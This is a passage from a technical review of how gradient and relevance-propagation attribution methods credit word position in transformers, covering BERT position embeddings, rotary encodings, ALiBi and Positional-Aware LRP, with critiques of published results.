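| IG, mask baseline, probability | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

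(The logit is the model's score before a sigmoid turns it into a probability. LIME hides random subsets of the words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs; these figures are for 3,000 subsets, with the unknown token in place of the hidden words. The row for the mean gradient is for the logit.)

The three IG rows cover eight configurations, since Bastings and colleagues ran each with 100 and with 1,000 steps. The number of steps made no difference to these figures. Depending on the other choices, precision ranged from 0.31 to 0.71 on SST2 for the same model and rule, and from 0.27 to 0.70 for a single planted token in the toxicity data. They also tried a padding baseline, which got only 0.10 to 0.27 on the rule about order.

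So IG can find or miss the shortcut in the same model, depending on settings that many papers don't mention. Lu and Datta's results for the two configurations they tested may also depend on such settings.

### Why some of the scores fail

The first two rows of the table use the same gradients. Taking the length of the vector finds nearly all the planted tokens, and taking the mean of its coordinates finds fewer than half. BERT's layer normalisation offers an explanation. Adding the same number to every coordinate of an embedding doesn't change the normalised vector, so the coordinates of the gradient must add up to zero:

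$$\sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{i,j}} = 0$$

If the gradient is taken before the normalisation, its mean is therefore only rounding error. Rounding errors tend to be larger where the gradient is larger, which may be why precision is still above chance. The detail missing from Lu and Datta matters because the wrong choice could ruin the saliency scores of a good model.

The table also shows that IG with a zero baseline matches gradient times input exactly. This holds for all nine combinations of dataset and rule, with either 100 or 1,000 steps, and for both logits and probabilities. Bastings and colleagues conclude that extra steps from a zero baseline make no difference.

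Layer normalisation may also cause this, because with a joint zero baseline it reduces IG to a multiple of gradient times input. That would also explain why the choice between logit and probability has no effect here. The sigmoid multiplies all the gradients at a given point by the same factor, so it can't change their ranking. IG's ranking changes only if that factor varies along the path, as it does with the mask baseline.

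This reading is a guess, because Bastings and colleagues do not say whether their zero baseline included the positions, and they report no completeness gaps. The results for their LSTM, which has no such normalisation, are consistent with it. On that model, IG from a zero baseline and gradient times input gave different results, such as 0.83 and 0.92 for the order rule on SST2.

The ranking of the methods also reverses on the LSTM. On the same rule, the gradient norm scored only 0.51 to 0.56, while IG from a zero baseline scored 0.80 to 0.95 when applied to the logit. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little, but no method was best on both architectures.

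### Finding the tokens is not finding the order

All of these scores are for tokens. With the planted pair, perfect precision shows that a method has found #0 and #1, but not that it has detected that their order matters, because a model that only needed both tokens to be present would have the same two tokens highlighted. For example, the rule with a second special token does not depend on order, and the length of the gradient again finds the two tokens, with a precision of 0.87 to 0.99.

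The winning method also can't be extended to positions, because it would give #0 and its position the same score under every rule.

The same classifiers could still properly test position scores. If the label depends on which of two planted tokens comes first, swapping them should reverse the answer, and that effect comes from their positions. If the second token only has to be present, order should have no effect. A faithful position score should therefore be high for the planted tokens in the first model and near zero in the second. This test would apply the logic of the duplicate tasks to real text, without a baseline that happens to satisfy the rule.

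### Newer tests

The models in both studies are now outdated, and no test from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the comparison on position embeddings. The closest recent work tests whether token scores favour certain positions when they shouldn't.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on rows of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so no place should get the top score more often than any other. They trained ten models of each type on each dataset and compared the distribution of top scores with an even one. The measure is 0 for a perfectly even distribution, and a method that always chose the same place would get about 0.92:

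| Model and method | "table", "the" and full stops | Full stops and commas | Unique punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| BERT, IG | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| ModernBERT, plain gradient | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| ModernBERT, IG | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

IG's scores are more even than the plain gradient's in every column, but this is weak evidence in IG's favour because random scores would be more even still.

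Random labels also don't guarantee a model that ignores position. A network that has learned nothing useful may still be more sensitive to the first token than to the tenth, in which case a faithful method should favour the first token. Kamp and colleagues expect the bias to come from the methods and not from the models, but their design can't establish this. They do point out that different methods give different results for the same model, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. Moving tokens around and recording the change in output would show how much.

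They also ran a test in which the models did learn the task, with both reaching F1 scores above 0.98. Each input joined three sentences, all of which expressed a cause or none of which did, and the data included all six orders of every three sentences. If one sentence decides the answer regardless of its position, it should receive the highest attribution score in every order, so each position should have the highest score equally often. For BERT, the last sentence had it somewhat more often. Here too, the model itself may give more weight to whatever comes last.

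The synthetic test in OrdShap, by Hill and colleagues, has known position effects, but it uses hand-written formulas, which have no position embeddings to score.

Building a transformer by hand would avoid the uncertainty about what a trained model has learned. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the mechanism is known exactly. A compiled duplicate detector could have position embeddings, and we could tell from its program whether it uses them.

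A compiled model would be an easy case for gradient methods, because it keeps different variables in separate, perpendicular parts of the vector. The contributions of the token and position embeddings would therefore be easy to separate, whereas in a trained model the embeddings can overlap in any direction. *Tracr* warns that results on compiled models may not carry over to real ones. A failure would still be informative, since a method that can't find word order in a compiled model is unlikely to find it in BERT.

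## Rotary encodings and attention biases, where there is no position vector

A gradient method can score a position embedding $p_i$ only if the model has one, as BERT and GPT-2 do. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and many other recent language models instead encode position inside the attention layers, so attribution to position needs either a different choice of input or a method that assigns credit inside the network.

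### Rotary encoding

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a vector with two coordinates at position $t$, the rotation is

$$R(t) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos t\theta & -\sin t\theta \\ \sin t\theta & \cos t\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle per position. A dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, so the attention score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ depends on their positions only through the distance:

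$$\big(R(i)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(j)\,k\big) = q\cdot R(j-i)\,k$$

For example, let the query and key both be (1, 0), with $\theta = 0.5$ radians. At positions 4 and 1, the rotated vectors are about (−0.42, 0.91) and (0.88, 0.48), and their dot product is 0.07. At positions 14 and 11, both rotated vectors differ from these, but their dot product is again 0.07. If the two tokens are neighbours, the dot product is 0.88.

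A real attention head has many such pairs of coordinates, each with its own $\theta$. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 64 pairs per head, with angles from 1 radian per position down to about 0.0001. Every layer applies the rotation again, but not to the value vectors.

### ALiBi

Attention with Linear Biases (ALiBi), from Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, is simpler. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

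$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - \lambda\,(i-j)\right), \qquad j \le i$$

The designer fixes the slope $\lambda$ before training. In a model with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. In the first head, a token ten positions back loses 5 from its score, which makes its weight about 150 times smaller than that of an equally relevant token at the current position. In the last head, the same token loses 0.04 from its score, which reduces its weight by about 4%. Some heads therefore attend mainly to the last few tokens, while others attend almost evenly to the whole context.

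### Position has no score at the input

In both designs the input at place $i$ is the token embedding alone, so $e_i = w_i$. Integrated Gradients (IG) gives one score per token, and by completeness these scores add up to $F(w) - F(w')$. The rotations or penalties stay at their normal values along the whole path. They affect the token scores, as position embeddings do when the baseline keeps them, but IG gives no separate score for position.

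The model still uses numbers to represent position. Let $t_i$ be the index that sets the rotation angles or distance penalties for token $i$. Normally $t_i = i$, but the formulas accept any real number, so $t_i$ can be treated as an input with its own derivative and IG score. The claims below about these scores are derived here rather than taken from a published source.

The indices enter the model only through their differences, so adding the same number $\delta$ to all of them leaves the output unchanged:

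$$F(w,\, t_1+\delta, \dots, t_n+\delta) = F(w,\, t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\delta$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i} = 0$$

If moving one token slightly to the right raises the output, moving all the others to the right by the same amount must lower it equally. Each derivative therefore measures the effect of moving one token relative to the rest.

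This has an awkward consequence for IG. An obvious baseline puts every token at the same index $s$, so that all the distances are zero. Take three tokens with indices 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that the output is the squared distance between the first and the last, $F = (t_3 - t_1)^2 = 4$:

| Shared index $s$ | First token | Second token | Third token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
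| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The sum is the output with the position encoding minus the output without it, and it never changes because the model's output is the same for every shared index. This is an improvement on position embeddings, where different shared vectors gave different totals. But the division among the tokens depends entirely on $s$, which has no effect on the model's output. Subtracting the average index first would give the symmetrical middle row, but that choice would only be a convention. A baseline that shuffles the indices avoids the problem, because a constant added to every index cancels in $t_i - t_{\sigma(i)}$.

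### Fractional indices

The integration path over position indices passes through fractional values, which are better behaved here than blends of position embeddings. A rotation by $2.5\,\theta$ is still a rotation, so it preserves the query's length, whereas some coordinate pairs shrink almost to zero halfway between two sine and cosine vectors.

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, used this property to run LLaMA on longer texts. To fit 8,192 tokens into the 2,048 positions covered in training, they divided every index by four, so that neighbouring tokens were a quarter of a position apart. They also bounded how far the attention score at a fractional distance can be from a straight line between the scores at the two nearest whole distances. For LLaMA's 128 coordinates per head, the bound is about 0.43 times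 the largest product of a query pair and a key pair.

A smooth score isn't necessarily one that the model can handle. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) points out that fractional indices produce rotation angles the model never met in training. Chen and colleagues' own measurements show the effect on a collection of books, before any further training:

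| Indices multiplied by | Tokens in the context | Perplexity of LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 7.20 |
| 1/4 | 8,192 | 16.10 |
| 1/8 | 16,384 | 112.13 |

On IG's path from a shared index of 0, the model receives the indices $\alpha t_i$, the same rescaling that Chen and colleagues tested. In their tests, the model predicted text much worse than usual at $\alpha = 1/4$, and its predictions were nearly useless at $\alpha = 1/8$. They also used longer texts as they compressed the indices, so a short sentence might suffer less. After 200 steps of training on compressed indices, the perplexity fell to 7.12 and 7.05, so the model can learn to read such inputs, though it reads them poorly without that training.

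ALiBi's penalties at fractional distances lie between those at whole distances. Halfway along the path from a shared index, each head has half its normal slope, which in a model with eight heads is the normal slope of the next head. But each head's weights were trained with its own normal slope, and no one seems to have measured how much this mismatch matters.

Most language models with these encodings also have a causal mask, so exchanging two indices is not the same as exchanging two words, just as with GPT-2's position embeddings. With ALiBi, exchanging indices can turn a penalty into a bonus, because a token that is earlier in the mask's order may now have the higher index. Shifting all the indices by the same amount changes nothing, so they can't account for absolute position. Yet *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* starts from the observation that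 trained rotary models do distinguish a token at position 50 from the same token at position 100. A score for the indices would miss whatever part of this difference comes from the mask.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns credit inside the network, so it can in principle stop at a rotation or a penalty. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer. At each step, a neuron's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a neuron $z = \sum_i u_i x_i$ with relevance $R_z$, each input receives

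$$R_i = \frac{u_i x_i}{z + \epsilon}\, R_z$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they get 6 and 2. An activation function passes its relevance straight through.

The guiding principle is conservation, which means that the relevance scores in every layer should add up to the score being explained (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). This resembles completeness, except that no baseline appears in the sum. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early use on transformers, applied the rule to rank attention heads but did not trace relevance back to the input.

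LRP has no explicit baseline, but it measures contributions from zero. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it as the input multiplied by a gradient with modified rules for some layers, so it is related to gradient times input. Like that method, it needs only one backward pass. Resource use matters for large models. *ICE* (2026), an evaluation of explanation methods, for example, includes IG for smaller encoders but omits it for models of 7 billion parameters or more because of memory.

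Attention needs another rule because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP that many later papers build on, splits the relevance of a product evenly between its two factors. It treats the position encoding as a constant, so the encoding receives no relevance.

### Positional-Aware LRP

In the NeurIPS paper *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that this omission loses an important part of the explanation. Their method, Positional-Aware LRP, redefines the input as a set of pairs, each containing a token embedding and a list of position encodings, one for every layer that uses position.

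For a position embedding added at the input, the ordinary rule for sums applies to each coordinate:

$$R(p_i) = \frac{p_i}{w_i + p_i + \epsilon}\, R(e_i)$$

and the token gets the rest. Sine and cosine embeddings follow the same rule, with their values treated as a fixed table.

Rotary encoding multiplies the query by a rotation matrix, so the rule for products applies. Half the relevance of the rotated query goes to the matrix, and so does half that of the rotated key. With $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_i$ for the rotated vectors,

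$$R\big(\text{rotation at place } i\big) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i)$$

For ALiBi, the rule for sums first divides an attention score's relevance between the query-key match and the distance term. It then divides the distance term's share between the indices $i$ and $j$, treating $i - j$ as the sum of $i$ and $-j$.

The method stores each layer's positional relevance separately, so that negative relevance from one layer can't cancel positive relevance from another. To get one score per token, it adds up only the positive parts of the token's own relevance and of its stored positional relevance from all layers.

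### A model where standard rules return zero

Bakish and colleagues motivate the method with a two-token model whose output depends only on position. Its single attention layer has zero query and key weights, so every query-key dot product is zero. The value weights are also zero, but an added constant $b$ makes both values equal $b$. The model has no softmax, and its distance term, $+(i-j)$, raises attention scores rather than lowering them.

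The second token gives the first an attention score of 1 and itself a score of 0, so the output is $1\cdot b + 0\cdot b = b$. With $b = 1$, there is a relevance of 1 to distribute, and AttnLRP proceeds as follows:

1. The product of score and value splits evenly, with 0.5 for each.
2. The value's 0.5 reaches a constant and weights of zero, so no token receives any of it.
3. The score's 0.5 would go to the query and key, but both are zero, so that half disappears as well.

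Both tokens end up with zero although the output is 1. Positional-Aware LRP does better at the third step, because the distance term makes up the whole score and receives the full 0.5.

Dividing that 0.5 between the two indices is less successful, because the result depends on where counting starts. With the tokens at positions 2 and 1, the rule gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ to the later index and $-1 \times 0.5 = -0.5$ to the earlier one. If counting starts at 0, the tokens are at positions 1 and 0, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. The distance and the model are the same in both cases, but the later token's score has halved. At positions 100 and 99, the scores would be 50 and −49.5. (The formula in the preprint lacks the minus sign, so as written it gives 50 and 49.5, which sum to 199 times the relevance being divided.) The ALiBi rule therefore has the same defect as an IG baseline at a shared index,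 and discarding negative scores makes it worse, since the large positive one remains.

The example also depends on omitting the softmax. A softmax would make the attention weights add up to 1. Since both values equal $b$, the output would then be $b$ at any distance, and the correct score for position would be zero.

A version of the example with a softmax does work if the values differ. Suppose the values are 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, with a penalty of 1 on the first token's attention score. The output is 0.73, compared with 0.5 without the penalty, so position contributes 0.23. AttnLRP has no term to which it can assign this contribution. The gap Bakish and colleagues point out is therefore real, although their example models ALiBi poorly.

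### Results on language models

The tests on language models hide tokens in order of their scores and track the output. AUAC summarises how strongly the model still supports its answer (higher is better), and AU-MSE summarises how far its output moves from the original (lower is better). Bakish and colleagues report both measures for two variants of the test, generation and pruning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B and TinyLlama on IMDB film reviews, and used LLaMA-3 8B without fine-tuning to answer multiple-choice questions and predict the next token of Wikipedia text. "Position only" ranks tokens by their positional relevance alone.

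| Model and task | Method | AUAC, generation | AU-MSE, generation | AUAC, pruning | AU-MSE, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, reviews | AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| | Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| | Full method | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| TinyLlama, reviews | AttnLRP | 0.803 | 8.065 | 0.792 | 4.030 |
| | Position only | 0.788 | 3.918 | 0.788 | 3.947 |
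| | Full method | 0.806 | 4.915 | 0.805 | 4.082 |
| LLaMA-3, multiple choice | AttnLRP | 0.365 | 66.399 | 0.354 | 68.856 |
| | Position only | 0.374 | 61.014 | 0.364 | 63.141 |
| | Full method | 0.377 | 61.285 | 0.368 | 63.424 |
| LLaMA-3, next token | AttnLRP | 0.559 | 41.704 | 0.559 | 42.003 |
| | Position only | 0.557 | 40.538 | 0.556 | 40.800 |
| | Full method | 0.562 | 40.474 | 0.561 | 40.735 |

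The full method beats AttnLRP in 15 of these 16 comparisons. The exception is AU-MSE for TinyLlama under pruning, although the preprint claims better scores on all metrics. The gains in AUAC are small, between 0.002 and 0.017, and the tables have no standard errors.

The largest gain reported in the preprint's text, a 51.41% improvement in AU-MSE for TinyLlama under generation, is also wrong for the full method. It matches the position-only row, where AU-MSE falls from 8.065 to 3.918. The full method reaches 4.915, an improvement of 39%. Even this depends on AttnLRP's oddly high score of 8.065, which is twice its own figure under pruning, whereas its two figures for every other model are fairly close. Under pruning, the three methods are within 4% of one another on TinyLlama.

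Keeping a separate store for each layer is essential. Without it, the scores on LLaMA-2 drop to 0.759 and 7.124 under generation and 0.758 and 7.158 under pruning, which is worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures.

Bakish and colleagues tested no model that uses ALiBi, so that rule has only the two-token example behind it.

### A fixed half for the rotation

The position-only scores beat AttnLRP in 9 of the 16 comparisons. Bakish and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that positional relevance carries a significant part of the signal.

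A more mundane explanation is that the rotary rule gives the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and key, regardless of how much it changes them. At position 0 the angle is zero, so the rotation matrix leaves the query unchanged but still receives half the relevance. The rotation of the slowest coordinate pairs also receives half, although they turn by only about 0.001 radians over the first ten positions.

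Suppose a model has no position encoding, and every query and key is multiplied by the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The same rule would give half the relevance to these matrices and produce a "positional" map anyway. The rule measures how much the queries and keys at each place mattered, layer by layer. That may well help to rank tokens, but it isn't specific to position. Inserting identity matrices and comparing the results would be an easy control.

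The identity matrix is also an example of a broader fault. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rules for products violate implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. It also tests a variant that sends relevance through the values but not the softmax. This variant agrees considerably better with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one token is removed. In a rotary or ALiBi model, however, position influences the output only through the softmax, so the variant would give position zero relevance. Leave-one-out scores don't test reordering, so the better agreement can't show that zero is correct, but it does suggest that positional relevance comes from the least reliable part of the calculation.

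### Images and the share of relevance

DeiT models are transformers that classify images. They cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token and add a learned position embedding to it, so the rule for sums applies but the part about fixed embeddings does not.

One test hides the least relevant patches first, so accuracy should stay high if the ranking is good. For the model's predicted class, the full method raised the score from 43.8 to 50.1 on the smallest DeiT, from 50.7 to 53.5 on the middle one and from 52.2 to 55.0 on the largest. When the most relevant patches are hidden first, accuracy should drop quickly. On this test, the method did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points.

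The maps also matched people's outlines of the objects slightly better, with pixel accuracy rising from 74.8% to 76.6% on the smallest model and by less than a percentage point on the other two. But agreement with an outline is evidence that a map looks plausible to people, not that it shows what the model used. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, its map should highlight the water, which would lower its score on this test. Bakish and colleagues expect positional relevance to matter for objects with a usual setting, such as boats on water.

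Position embeddings received 16.75% of the total relevance in the smallest DeiT, 22.39% in the middle one and 9.22% in the largest. Bakish and colleagues use these shares to show that leaving position out violates conservation. They are right, because the remaining scores no longer add up to the output.

The shares are poor estimates of how much position matters, though. DeiT adds a learned constant to every patch embedding, so the shift by $c$ also works here, using that constant and the classification token instead of the token table. Because the rule divides each sum in proportion to its parts, the shares change with $c$ even though the predictions don't. Conservation holds for every choice of $c$, just as completeness holds for every baseline.

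### What hiding tokens can test

All the perturbation tests hide tokens or patches and leave the others where they are. They measure whether adding positional relevance to a token's score improves the ranking of tokens, and it usually does. They don't measure whether the positional part reflects the effect of position, so a score unrelated to order could pass if it happened to be high for important words.

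IMDB may be a poor choice of task for this evaluation, since Hill and colleagues found that the order of sentences in its reviews hardly mattered to their DistilBERT classifier. LLaMA-2 may be different, and the order of words within a sentence may matter more, but a positional map's good performance on IMDB does not prove sensitivity to order. A direct test would move tokens and check whether the positional scores predict the change in the model's output.

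The final scores don't satisfy conservation either, because the method discards negative parts. Suppose that in one coordinate the token embedding is 2, the position embedding is −1.9, and their sum of 0.1 has a relevance of 1. The rule assigns 20 to the token and −19 to the position. These add up to 1, as conservation requires, but the method then discards the −19. The proof of conservation for rotary models also has a gap. It assumes that the relevance of the tokens alone equals the output, then concludes that the relevance of tokens and positions together equals the same output. For the same token scores, both can hold only if the positional relevance sums to zero.

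### Profiles by place

A different way to study position in these models is to compute ordinary token scores and plot them against place. In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Datta, Wang and colleagues, in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a paper at an ICLR 2025 workshop, applied IG to such prompts and found that later examples generally got higher scores. They report that this agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients, and that IG reliably captures the influence of individual examples. (Theo Datta is not the Datta of Lu and Datta.)

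Such a profile describes how influence varies along the prompt, which is useful to know when choosing where to put an important example. It doesn't say how much position contributed to a particular prediction. Suppose a model adds up two examples and gives the later one twice the weight:

$$F = x_1 + 2x_2$$

If both examples push towards "yes" with a strength of 1, the output is 3 in either order. If the first pushes towards "yes" (1) and the second towards "no" (−1), the output is −1, and swapping them changes it to 1, so order decides the answer. Yet the scores by place have the same sizes, 1 and 2, in both cases.

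The content of the examples can also distort a profile if certain examples tend to come last. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) guards against this by mixing 10 relevant examples with 40 distractors and randomising their order over 30 seeds. In every model, the length of the gradient at each example followed a U-shape, with higher values at both ends of the prompt. But the accuracy of the diffusion language models fell steadily as the relevant examples moved away from the question, without recovering at the far end, so the gradient profile was partly wrong about the effect of position in these models.

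An attribution profile can also depend partly on the method that produced it. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) compared several attribution methods on the same models. On some tasks, every method except gradient times input favoured examples at the beginning or end of the prompt. They also found that gradient-based scores generally become harder to interpret as models get larger. In the three-sentence test of Kamp and colleagues, position bias in ModernBERT's positive examples was 0.11 with one Shapley-based method and 0.01 with LIME.

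Work from 2026 continues in this style. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses layer conductance, a relative of IG that credits the internal vector at each place in a chosen layer. With $h_{\ell,i,d}$ for coordinate $d$ of the vector at place $i$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

$$C_\ell(i) = \sum_d \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{\ell,i,d}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{\ell,i,d}}{\partial \alpha}\; d\alpha$$

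The first factor is how sensitive the output is to that coordinate, and the second is how fast the coordinate changes as the input moves along the path. The method then rescales the scores in each layer to sum to 1. This gives a separate profile for each layer, which input-level IG can't provide. But the path starts from zero embeddings, and after the rescaling, one position's score can rise simply because another's fell.

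*PosIR* (2026), a benchmark for document search, plots gradient length along the document for two models, averaged over 3,131 pairs of queries and documents. NV-Embed-v2, which does worse when the answer is near the start of a document, has low gradients over the first fifth of the tokens. Qwen3-Embedding-8B favours the start, but its gradients spike at the very end. *PosIR* tentatively attributes the spike to the model's use of the last token's vector as the summary of the whole document, and notes that a causal test is still needed.

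*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) intervened on position directly by removing the positional term from the attention scores of the heads most involved in in-context learning, then recomputing those scores. As the paper had predicted, the term raised attention to later examples. But after its removal, attention still differed between the original and reversed order of examples. The paper's explanation is that position had already affected the vectors in earlier layers, so removing the term from a few heads does not remove the whole effect of position.
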